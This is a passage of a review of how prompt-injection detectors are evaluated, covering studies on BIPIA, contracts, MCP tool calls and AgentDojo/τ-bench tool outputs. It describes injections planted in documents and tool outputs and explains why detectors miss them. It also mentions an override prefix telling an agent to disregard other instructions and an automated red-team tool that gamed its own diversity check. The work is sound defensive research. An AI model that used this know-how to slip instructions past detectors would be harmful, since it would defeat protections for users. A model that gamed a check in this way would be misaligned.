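The 150 behaviour-changing injections come from five BIPIA types with five instructions each, so they contain at most 25 different instructions. Biswas gives a 95% interval of 62.0% to 76.7% for the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate on them, which is equivalent to a recall of 23.3% to 38.0%. The calculation resamples the injected documents as if they were independent, although many share an instruction, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

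The host texts were also short. Biswas checked the length of 250 indirect inputs to make sure that no detector had cut off the added instruction. None had, but the median input, including the instruction, was only 19 tokens, or perhaps 15 words, and many inputs were closer in length to a single sentence than to a normal email.

### How confident the misses are

Biswas's main interest was how low the missed attacks scored, which the paper measures as severity. If $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$, then

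$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i).$$

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 have a severity of 0.997. Biswas calculated severity wherever a classifier missed at least ten attacks, and every value was between 0.99 and 1.00. The prompted model's severity was 1.000 on every collection.

Much of this follows from the low thresholds, because a missed attack scores below the threshold $t$ and so has a severity above $1-t$. For the larger Prompt Guard, with a threshold of 0.004, severity could not have been lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of 0.001 to 0.007, between a thirtieth and a half of the relevant threshold. They were therefore not just borderline cases, and an operator who sent inputs with middling scores to a human reviewer would not have caught them.

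The usual check on whether scores work as probabilities is calibration error. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the inputs that score 0.05 are attacks. To calculate the error, an evaluator sorts all $N$ inputs into bins by score. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ inputs, the evaluator compares the average score with the actual share of attacks:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share of attacks}_b\bigr|.$$

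Suppose 1,000 inputs include ten attacks, and a useless detector gives every input a score of 0.001. All the inputs fall into one bin, where the average score is 0.001 and the share of attacks is 0.01. The calibration error is only 0.009, although the detector has missed all ten attacks and each miss has a severity of 0.999.

Biswas proves that if a detector misses $m$ attacks out of $N$ inputs and gives each a score of at most $e$, severity is at least $1-e$, but the misses add at most $m/N$ to the calibration error. This is because each miss is one of $N$ inputs and can widen the gap by at most one. Ten misses can add at most 0.01 when there are 1,000 inputs, and at most 0.0001 when there are 100,000. Calibration error is therefore least sensitive to missed attacks when attacks are rare, as they are in live traffic.

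The larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 on the harmful indirect test, but its error on the 60 attacks alone was 0.907. Because attacks made up only 60 of the 838 inputs, a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an overall error of about 0.072, only slightly worse than Prompt Guard's.

Calibration error is still the right measure of whether a detector's scores match how often inputs with those scores turn out to be attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack and a detector can't tell attacks from other inputs, 0.001 is a perfectly calibrated score for every input, including the attacks. High severity can therefore mean that a detector cannot recognise the attacks, even when its scores are accurate as probabilities.

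### What the host text does to the score

Biswas varied the instruction's wording and placement separately to find out why the classifiers missed so many indirect injections. The instruction either had harmful wording or asked for a change of behaviour in harmless words, and it either stood alone or appeared inside a host document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
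|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised indirect injections should score an instruction higher inside a document than on its own, because instructions don't belong there. None of the three detectors did this to a useful extent. Biswas concludes that they respond to harmful content, regardless of whether someone has inserted an instruction. The larger Prompt Guard fits this description, since the wording changed its score far more than the document did. ProtectAI's classifier doesn't fit it well, because it scored the harmless wording more than twice as high as the harmful wording when the instructions stood alone.

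Average scores also don't determine recall. ProtectAI's average for harmless wording in a document is 0.070, above the classifier's threshold of 0.028, but a few high scores may have raised the average while most of the inputs scored close to zero.

Placing an instruction in a document also makes the input longer, so length alone could have lowered ProtectAI's score. Biswas tested this by surrounding the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding. Length can't explain the difference because it was the same in both. The larger Prompt Guard scored near zero throughout, so the surrounding text had little room to lower its score.

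Scoring the same padding without the instruction would make the padding result easier to interpret. If the padding alone also scored about 0.600, the classifier would be reacting to odd-looking text, and the high score would not show that it had detected the instruction. The low score in coherent text would still count as a miss.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, found similar effects in legal contracts. They tested eleven detectors, including the three classifiers that Biswas used, with the threshold at 0.5. They scored each planted instruction alone and then inside 60 contracts, counting only contracts that the detector had not flagged when clean. They also planted two harmless passages to check whether a detector was merely reacting to the edit.

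Four of the inserted instructions resembled conventional prompt injections. The first version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged three of them when it was given the instructions alone, but it flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. The second version flagged all four alone but only 9% of the contracts that contained them, the same share it flagged when the insertions were harmless. Both 9% figures are based on only 11 contracts, because the second version had flagged the other 49 before anything was inserted.

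The larger Prompt Guard flagged only two of the four instructions when they appeared alone, but it still flagged those two in 90% of the contracts, so host text doesn't always hide an injection. Five other instructions used the language of contracts, and this detector flagged none of them, even alone. It similarly scored Biswas's harmlessly worded instructions near zero everywhere.

Heimann and colleagues found that, for some detectors, the choice of contract accounted for up to 97% of the variation in scores. Recall in such a test depends heavily on which host texts the evaluator picks. Comparing each injected contract with its own clean copy removes most of that effect.

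These experiments show why a bare instruction is a poor test of indirect injection. ProtectAI's classifier would be credited with detecting an instruction that it misses once the instruction is in a document. The correct label also depends on the host, so a detector that sees only the instruction cannot determine it. A request to translate a passage into French is ordinary when a user types it, and becomes an injection only when it appears in an email that the user wanted summarised.

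Biswas first used bare BIPIA instructions but dropped that version for this reason. In a second attempt, Biswas placed the instructions in documents but used a home-made classifier trained on direct prompts. The classifier flagged almost every document, clean or injected, because they all looked different from its training data, so it would have seemed the best detector in the study if judged on recall alone.

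### Which planted instructions count as attacks

Biswas then ran the published classifiers on BIPIA's full range of attacks and found almost no difference between the scores of injected and clean documents. Many of the planted instructions were ordinary requests, such as one for a book recommendation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, describes BIPIA's injected sentences as plain commands, some of which ask for an altered answer. Biswas decided that a detector was arguably right to score the ordinary requests low and kept only the seven types described above.

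That decision is reasonable if an operator wants to stop harm, since an unwanted book recommendation hardly matters. But a request planted in someone else's email is still a prompt injection in the usual sense, and an operator who wants the model to ignore all such requests would count these misses. The two operators could run the same detector on the same documents and correctly report very different recall.

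The boundary between harmless tasks and behaviour-changing attacks is also hard to draw. Biswas gives translating a response as an example of a harmless task, yet includes the category "Language Translation" among the behaviour-changing attacks. ProtectAI's classifier caught three of the 30 injections in that category, and the larger Prompt Guard caught five. Dropping the category would have raised ProtectAI's recall on behaviour-changing injections from 30.7% to about 36%.

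Testing whether an injection works is more objective than judging whether it looks harmful. Biswas gave the 210 injected documents to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and asked for a summary, with no other defence in place. For some categories, a program checked the output for a sign of success, such as an emoji or text in another language. For the rest, a language model judged the output. Biswas also ran the clean documents through the models to subtract cases in which a model produced the same output without an injection.

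The larger model followed the injected instructions 41% of the time and the smaller one 43%, but these rates indicate little about the damage. Emoji requests worked every time on both models and accounted for 30 of the roughly 86 successes on the larger one. More than a third of the successful attacks on that model therefore did nothing worse than put emoji in a summary.

The injections that the detectors missed were about as likely to work as those they caught. On the larger model, the success rate was 38% for the injections ProtectAI missed (interval 31% to 46%) and 46% for those it caught (34% to 58%). For the larger Prompt Guard, it was 44% for misses and 37% for catches. The intervals overlap, but they are wide enough that there could be a moderate difference in either direction.

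### Recall when many attacks would fail

More than half of the planted injections failed on both models even without a detector. Removing them, as software testers remove equivalent mutants, would give a second kind of recall, the share of working injections that a detector catches. If $r$ is ordinary recall, $s_c$ the success rate of the injections it catches and $s_m$ the success rate of those it misses, then

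$$\text{recall on working injections} = \frac{r s_c}{r s_c + (1-r)s_m}.$$

If the injections a detector catches would succeed as often as the ones it misses, its recall on working injections equals its overall recall, $r$. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI's classifier caught 32% of all 210 injections and 36% of those that worked on the larger model. The larger Prompt Guard caught 44% of all the injections and 40% of the working ones. Excluding failed injections would have changed recall little here, but it would matter a lot for a detector that mostly caught clumsy attacks. Suppose a detector has 80% recall, and the attacks it catches would work 10% of the time, while those it misses would work 60% of the time. It catches only 40% of the attacks that would have worked.

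Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found differences of this kind among detectors that read a model's internal activity while it processes a text. For each of two models, they used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs, and recorded which injections the model obeyed. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen injection above a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

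On the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the detector PIShield, trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, scored 0.898 on failed injections but only 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, scored higher on successful injections (0.949) than on failed ones (0.691). Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise, and therefore reject, an obvious injection. They also warn that successful and failed attacks may differ in wording, length or source, and they deliberately strengthened some attacks until they worked.

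An injection that fails on one model may work on another, or on the same model with a different user request, whereas an equivalent mutant behaves like the original program under every test. BIPIA's instructions worked about 12% of the time on an average 2023 model and 31% of the time on GPT-4, so removing the failures would give a different test set for each model. The presence of a planted instruction is a more stable label, and it suits an operator who wants to know about every attempt. Recall on working injections is more useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, provided the test uses the operator's own model and tasks.

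Reporting results for successful and failed injections separately avoids having to choose which to count. PIShield and Attention Tracker looked equally good on all 2,000 injections, scoring 0.793 and 0.794. Of those injections, 40% had succeeded. If only 10% had succeeded, and each detector's scores on successful and failed injections had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored about 0.87 and Attention Tracker about 0.72.

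## Eighteen datasets, each held out in turn

BIPIA covers one family of planted injections. Developers usually train a detector on several datasets and test it on examples held out from the same datasets, and the results tend to look excellent. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity tested whether such a detector also works on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content and attempts to extract a password, as well as prompt injections. Two datasets used the same password game, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron, and six contain both.

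Fomin ran each text through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the 4,096 numbers that represent the end of the user's message in the model's final layer. The detector was a linear classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether the text was an attack.

In an ordinary test, the evaluator shuffles all the texts together, trains on four-fifths of them and tests on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps them apart:

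1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the classifier on the other 16.
3. Score every text in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put it back and repeat with the next one, until each dataset has had its turn.

In the ordinary test, the classifier scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text 99.6% of the time. With whole datasets left out, it did so 91.2% of the time. This drop of 8.4 percentage points means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000. With three other language models in place of Llama, the drop was between 8 and 17 points.

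Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on each one.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, ordinary split | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Both | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Both | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard | Both | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Both | 80.2% | 77.7% |

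Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it equals recall. The share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On the Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset has only 116 official test texts, so its small gap means little.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Mosscap consists of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. Fomin gave every example the same opening instructions, which told the model the password and forbade revealing it. A classifier trained on part of Mosscap can score well on the rest by learning that texts with those instructions are attacks. Such a classifier would also flag harmless messages to the same chatbot, such as a question about the weather.

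The Enron result probably has a similar explanation. Two of the other datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, also contain emails, but all of LLMail's texts and 95% of BIPIA's are attacks. Without Enron, the classifier trains on emails that are nearly all malicious, so it can learn to associate emails with attacks.

The 18 datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which one a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active for any one text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play.

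Fomin then checked which features the attack classifier relied on only because a particular dataset was present. The classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight. If $w_j$ is its weight with all the datasets in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier. Leaving out a single dataset usually changes the weight very little, but leaving out one collection of emails lowers it to 0.4. The feature's retention is 0.2, so most of its apparent value came from that collection.

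Fomin called a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Google's Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Removing all 14 of these features changed the average held-out score by only 0.1 points. Fomin concludes that other features carried the same information and does not claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. None of seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

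Leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack from training, so some of the drop could come from unfamiliar attacks. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on the three datasets of indirect injections was 62.3% when each was left out alone and 61.6% when all three were left out together, so training on two of them helped very little with the third.

BIPIA allows a more direct check because its small harmless portion comes from the same source as its attacks. With BIPIA left out of training, the classifier ranked BIPIA's attacks above its harmless texts only 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

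Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found an even clearer case in their own test data. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect language models to tools. They built a detector for it, CASCADE, and finished collecting a test set of 5,000 records in April 2026. When they later audited each record, they found that 66% were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated part of a tool call. Four wrappers appeared only around attacks, and the fifth appeared only around harmless text.

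A rule that looked only for the four attack wrappers caught 72.8% of the attacks in the set, with no false alarms. A list of 93 hand-written patterns caught 61.1% and flagged 6% of the harmless records. Almost every wrapped text also appeared in the set without its wrapper, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the two. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the harmless texts without the wrapper, but only 3.2% of the same texts with it. For attacks, the wrapper raised recall from 86.0% to 98.0%. Some of that gain is legitimate, because the attack wrappers contained phrases typical of injections, but it doesn't show that the detector had recognised the text inside.

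### Released detectors on indirect attacks

Fomin also tested detectors that companies had released, along with a Llama model prompted to act as one. The table compares their recall on indirect injections with that of Fomin's own classifier at the same false-positive rate. Fomin tested the classifier on datasets left out of its training.

| Detector | FPR | Recall on indirect injections | Fomin's classifier at the same FPR |
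|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Prompted Llama model | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

Fomin claims that the new classifier leads all three at matched false-positive rates, but Prompt Guard 2 was well ahead of it at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Llama Guard's low recall is unsurprising, since Meta designed it to recognise harmful content. Of two dedicated injection detectors, the second version of ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of the harmless texts, while Deepset's caught more than 99.9% but flagged 82.4%.

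These recall figures are hard to interpret because the harmless texts were mostly ordinary prompts and Enron emails, not clean versions of the documents that held the injections. In Biswas's test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1% of harmless direct prompts but 14.5% of clean BIPIA documents. Some of the 37.3% in the table may therefore have been flagged because of the documents rather than the injections. A released detector's training data may also overlap with a public test set such as BIPIA.

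The prompted model shows how misleading an average false-positive rate can be. Fomin tried four versions of its instructions, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. With the highest-recall version, which told it to act as a security analyst, the model flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall but 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails. Its high recall is therefore poor evidence that it was responding to the injections.

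### Harmless text that is hard to pass

Leaving out a dataset does not stop a classifier from relying on a feature that the remaining attacks share and the harmless texts lack. Fomin's classifier caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset of injected tool outputs, without training on it. But none of the five harmless-only datasets consists of tool outputs, so the classifier may have reacted to the format. The same method caught none of the InjecAgent injections when Qwen-3.5-2B was the underlying language model.

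In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) used a stricter version of the test that leaves out one attack source and one harmless source together. Narendra also screened the sources for overlap. A source failed if more than 5% of its texts shared a run of 13 words with texts from other sources of the same class, or if more than 5% were close paraphrases of those texts. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, failed because about 15% of its texts were close paraphrases.

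On indirect injections, Narendra's classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless texts passed) of 91% to 92%. But the harmless sources were again general prompts and emails, while two of the four attack sources came from tests of agents that use tools. The classifiers may therefore have recognized some attacks by their format, and only matched controls would rule this out.

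Another approach is to write harmless text that resembles an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of 339 such sentences called NotInject. They ranked words by their frequency in known injections and in harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real connection to attacks.

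GPT-4o-mini wrote sentences that used the remaining trigger words innocently, such as a question about whether a programmer can ignore a warning. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two, and a third contain three. Li and Liu then checked by hand that every sentence was harmless.

Four open detectors, including ProtectAI's and Meta's, each had an accuracy below 60% on NotInject. Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so their false-positive rates were above 40%. Newer safety classifiers do much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite flagged two of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged none.

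A detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score on NotInject, so NotInject is useful only alongside a measure of recall. Narendra found that a ShieldGemma model's verdicts on indirect injections were no better than chance.

Developers can also train specifically for this kind of test. Shire and Kim added difficult harmless examples to their training data, which nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples they put together themselves but left most of the false alarms on security-related prompts from public collections. They tried every threshold, and none kept false alarms on those public prompts to 10% while maintaining good overall detection. A detector that does well on NotInject may therefore still raise false alarms on real prompts from security staff.

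Jacob and colleagues dealt with the source problem by building many of their injections out of harmless examples. Their test set, PromptShield, contains two kinds of harmless text. Conversational data is what people type to a chatbot. Application data combines a developer's instruction, such as a request for a summary, with the material to process. To make an injection, they added a second task to that material, so the injected and harmless versions share sources and a format. The sources and the phrases introducing the added task differ between training and testing.

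PromptShield's conversational data contains no injections, because a person chatting directly with a model has no application to attack. Including this data tests whether a detector could screen all of a model company's traffic. The table shows how recall falls as the limit on false positives gets stricter.

| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
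| Prompt Guard, first version | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield's own detector, 8B | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of injections at 1% FPR in its own tests, more than five times the share it caught here. PromptShield's own detector scored a random injection higher than a random harmless text 99.8% of the time, yet it missed more than half of the injections at the strictest FPR limit.

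The comparison favours PromptShield's detector because it trained on injections made with the same four templates as many of the test injections. Jacob and colleagues set every threshold on the test data, and later wrote that they should have used separate data. An operator who chose a threshold in advance would probably not get exactly the intended false-positive rate. Training on conversations reduced false alarms on chat, but at the strictest threshold it lowered recall on application data from 70.9% to 53.7%.

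Lakera, which sells a detector called Lakera Guard, publishes a test named PINT. The test has 3,007 English inputs, including injections from public datasets and from Lakera's own database, real chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives", which are harmless inputs with words or patterns typical of injections. Lakera keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them, and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on them.

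Secrecy protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking the labels or looking for duplicates. Lakera's promise covers only the inputs in PINT. If Lakera Guard trains on other injections from the same company database, its PINT score is closer to a score on an ordinary split than to one on a dataset left out of training. Other companies' detectors would not have that advantage.

### Wrong labels and decision rules

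Most evaluators who combine public datasets inherit their labels. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took their labels from the original collections or from the templates they used, and nobody checked the labels independently. During the audit, they read eight randomly chosen records that the full CASCADE system had flagged despite a "harmless" label. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, followed by text meant to defeat a model's safety rules. CASCADE was right to flag that record, but the test counted it as a false positive.

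Eight records are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but even rare ones matter at low false-positive rates. If a share $e$ of the inputs labelled harmless are really attacks, and a detector has a true false-positive rate of $f$ and a recall of $r$, the test will show a false-positive rate of

$$(1-e)f + er.$$

If 1% of the inputs labelled harmless are actually attacks, a detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless inputs will have a measured false-positive rate of about 0.9%, nine times the true one. To get the measured rate down to 0.1%, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed most of the mislabelled attacks, and it would then miss many of the correctly labelled ones too. The problem is worse for better detectors, because they catch more of the mislabelled attacks.

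The audit also showed that CASCADE's results depend heavily on what counts as a flag. CASCADE can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. If referrals count as flags, its recall is 94.8% and its false-positive rate is 11.7%. If only blocked inputs count, the same run has a recall of 0.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The higher recall depends on people checking the 68.5% of all records that CASCADE referred.

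Adding a language model to review some of the referred inputs raised recall from 0.8% to 42.3% when only blocked inputs counted. Recall didn't change when referrals counted too, because the model only turned referrals into blocks. Anyone who saw only the second measure would have concluded that the reviewer made no difference.

### The same attack many times over

Of the 5,000 records in the audited set, 1,351 were extra copies of other records. Removing them changed recall by less than a percentage point. Removing the wrapped texts as well left 1,255 distinct records. On these, recall fell from 94.8% to 85.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 11.7% to 21.1%. CASCADE works partly by comparing inputs with a set of reference texts, most of which were in the test set. Among unwrapped attacks, it caught 92.4% of those that were also reference texts and 83.2% of the others.

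Repeats can be much harder to spot when the wording changes. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team from three universities ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The team then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy did so in 11.

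The researchers think that the tools kept reusing a few successful tricks in new words. Both tools had checks for variety, but these measured differences in wording, and one tool had learned to pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Forty tasks make a small test, although the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. The experiment was about training agents, but such a repetitive collection would also cause problems in a test of recall.

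Repeated attacks can skew the recall figure. Suppose a test has ten different attacks, one of which appears 910 times and the other nine 10 times each. A detector that catches only the common attack has a recall of 91%, although it misses nine of the ten attacks. That figure may still be a fair estimate for an operator whose attackers repeat themselves just as much, as people who plant injections on real web pages often do, but it is a bad guide to how the detector would handle other attacks.

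Repeats also make recall look more certain than it is, because results on variants of the same attack are not independent. For $n$ injections in groups of $m$ variants each, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent injections that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 injections, made from 100 attacks with ten variants each. If variants of the same attack were no more alike than unrelated attacks, the correlation $\rho$ would be 0 and the 95% interval for recall would be about 88% to 92%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the test gives only as much information as about 182 independent injections, and the interval is 85% to 94%. If the detector always catches all the variants of an attack or misses them all, the test gives as much information as 100 independent injections. The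 interval is then 83% to 94%, and generating another ten variants of each attack would not narrow it.

If an evaluator knows which records belong together, they can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups instead of single records. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped each text with its copies and wrapped versions, which sorted the 5,000 records into 1,286 groups. For the hand-written patterns, the interval for the false-positive rate widened from 5.0%–7.4% to 4.0%–8.2%. The set contains 1,521 harmless records, but 500 independent ones would give an interval about as wide. They grouped records only by shared text, so two differently worded versions of the same trick still counted as independent.

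## Injections replayed inside an agent's tool outputs

Fomin's harmless texts were mostly prompts and emails, whereas a detector that protects an agent mostly reads database records, file listings and short confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu tested fifteen released detectors on tool outputs like these, and on BIPIA for comparison. A detector's recall on one test poorly predicted its recall on another.

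### Two simulated workplaces and a set of attacks

Liu built the test from agent benchmarks designed by other researchers. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings in which an agent works for a user: an office with email, a calendar and shared files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each of its 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, comes with a list of tool calls that solves it. The simulated data contains placeholders, such as the body of an incoming email, that an evaluator can fill with an injection.

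*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent looks up and changes orders or reservations in a database, while a language model plays the customer. Each task again has a list of correct actions, but τ-bench contains no attacks.

For τ-bench, Liu therefore borrowed attacks from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024). It has 62 attacker instructions, of which 30 would harm the user directly, for instance by unlocking the front door, and 32 would steal data. GPT-4 drafted them, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a detail the agent needed to carry them out. Zhan and colleagues added the missing details by hand, because an agent that stopped to ask for them would have appeared to resist the attack. Each instruction also has a stronger version that begins with a fixed instruction to disregard everything else.

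### Running the same calls twice

Liu's method has three steps:

1. Run the benchmark's correct tool calls for a task and record every output. Nobody has planted anything yet, so all the outputs are harmless.
2. Plant an injection in the simulated data and run exactly the same calls again.
3. Compare each output with its twin from the first run. If they differ, label the second one injected. If they are identical, label it harmless.

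Neither run uses a language model, because a model might choose different calls each time, or obey the injection and abandon the task, and the outputs would then differ for other reasons. The method also requires tools that always return the same output for the same call. On a live system, a new message or a changed timestamp would make two outputs differ, and the evaluator would wrongly label the second one as injected.

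At first, Liu searched each output for the planted text. This failed because AgentDojo returns its records in YAML, a format that breaks long passages into shorter lines and adds escape characters. A search for "the meeting has moved to Friday" finds nothing if the output has a line break and some spaces after "moved". Liu's search labelled every output that carried one particular attack as harmless.

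That attack accounts for 144 of the 432 injected outputs in Liu's main AgentDojo set. If the wrong labels had stayed, these 144 would have made up a fifth of the outputs labeled harmless. A detector that caught 70% of them and flagged nothing harmless would have shown a false-positive rate of about 14%. Comparing twins avoids the problem because the tool's formatting no longer matters.

The twins sometimes differ by more than the added attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. The injected output has then lost some ordinary text as well as gained an attack, and either change could affect a detector's score.

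### What the two test sets contain

The first run of AgentDojo's tasks produced 339 clean outputs. For the second run, Liu used three attack templates, each with fixed wording around the attacker's request, and filled every placeholder in a task's data at once. This run produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

Those totals imply that each template changed the same 144 outputs and left the other 195 unchanged. The harmless group is therefore 195 outputs, each counted three times. It includes no clean versions of the injected outputs, because it contains only outputs that the attacker's text never reached.

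The missing twins matter for detectors that react to the host text. With its threshold at 0.5, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs and 20.0% of the 195, so it must have flagged about 42% of the other 144. It flagged 73% of those 144 once they contained injections. For the second version of ProtectAI's classifier, the corresponding figures are 44% and 59%. Much of the apparent recall at that threshold therefore comes from outputs that the detectors would have flagged without an injection.

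Liu had to choose where to put the injections in τ-bench, and chose product names, reasoning that a marketplace seller writes them. Replaying 675 shop and airline tasks gave 1,533 clean outputs, and adding InjecAgent's instructions to the ends of product names gave 584 injected ones. All the clean outputs serve as harmless examples here, including the clean versions of the injected outputs. But a sentence-long instruction looks odd in a product name, and might be easier to detect there than in a customer review, where InjecAgent might have put it.

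### Recall on three benchmarks

Liu started with the most downloaded injection detectors on Hugging Face and added several from 2026 that were designed for agents. Liu excluded two candidates because they flagged every harmless passage from a collection of software documentation. The table shows recall at 1% FPR for eight of the fifteen detectors and for Liu's two prompted models.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
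|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Qwen model | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Prompted Llama model | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

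An operator who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses 98% of the AgentDojo injections. PIGuard scores a random injected output above a random harmless one 83% of the time, but it also gives some harmless outputs extremely high scores. A message confirming a password change, for example, scored 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets nearly all the injections through.

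Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its perfect score on τ-bench would be convincing even if each of the 62 attacks counted only once, because the Wilson interval for 62 out of 62 starts at 94%. That interval applies only to attacks like InjecAgent's, planted in product names.

The AgentDojo figures are less certain than they look. The 585 harmless outputs are three copies each of 195 distinct outputs. Flagging one distinct output gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and flagging two gives just over 1%, so the threshold for a 1% limit depends on one or two unusual outputs. For the Llama model, Liu reports a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% and attributes its width to a few harmless outputs with high scores. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation resampled the copies as if they were separate outputs.

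Liu also set each threshold on the test's own harmless outputs, as Jacob and colleagues had done, which favours every detector.

### Whether rankings carry over

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. (It has no connection with the τ in τ-bench.) Take every possible pair of detectors and check whether the one with higher recall on the first test also has higher recall on the second. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are no ties among the $n$ detectors, then

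$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

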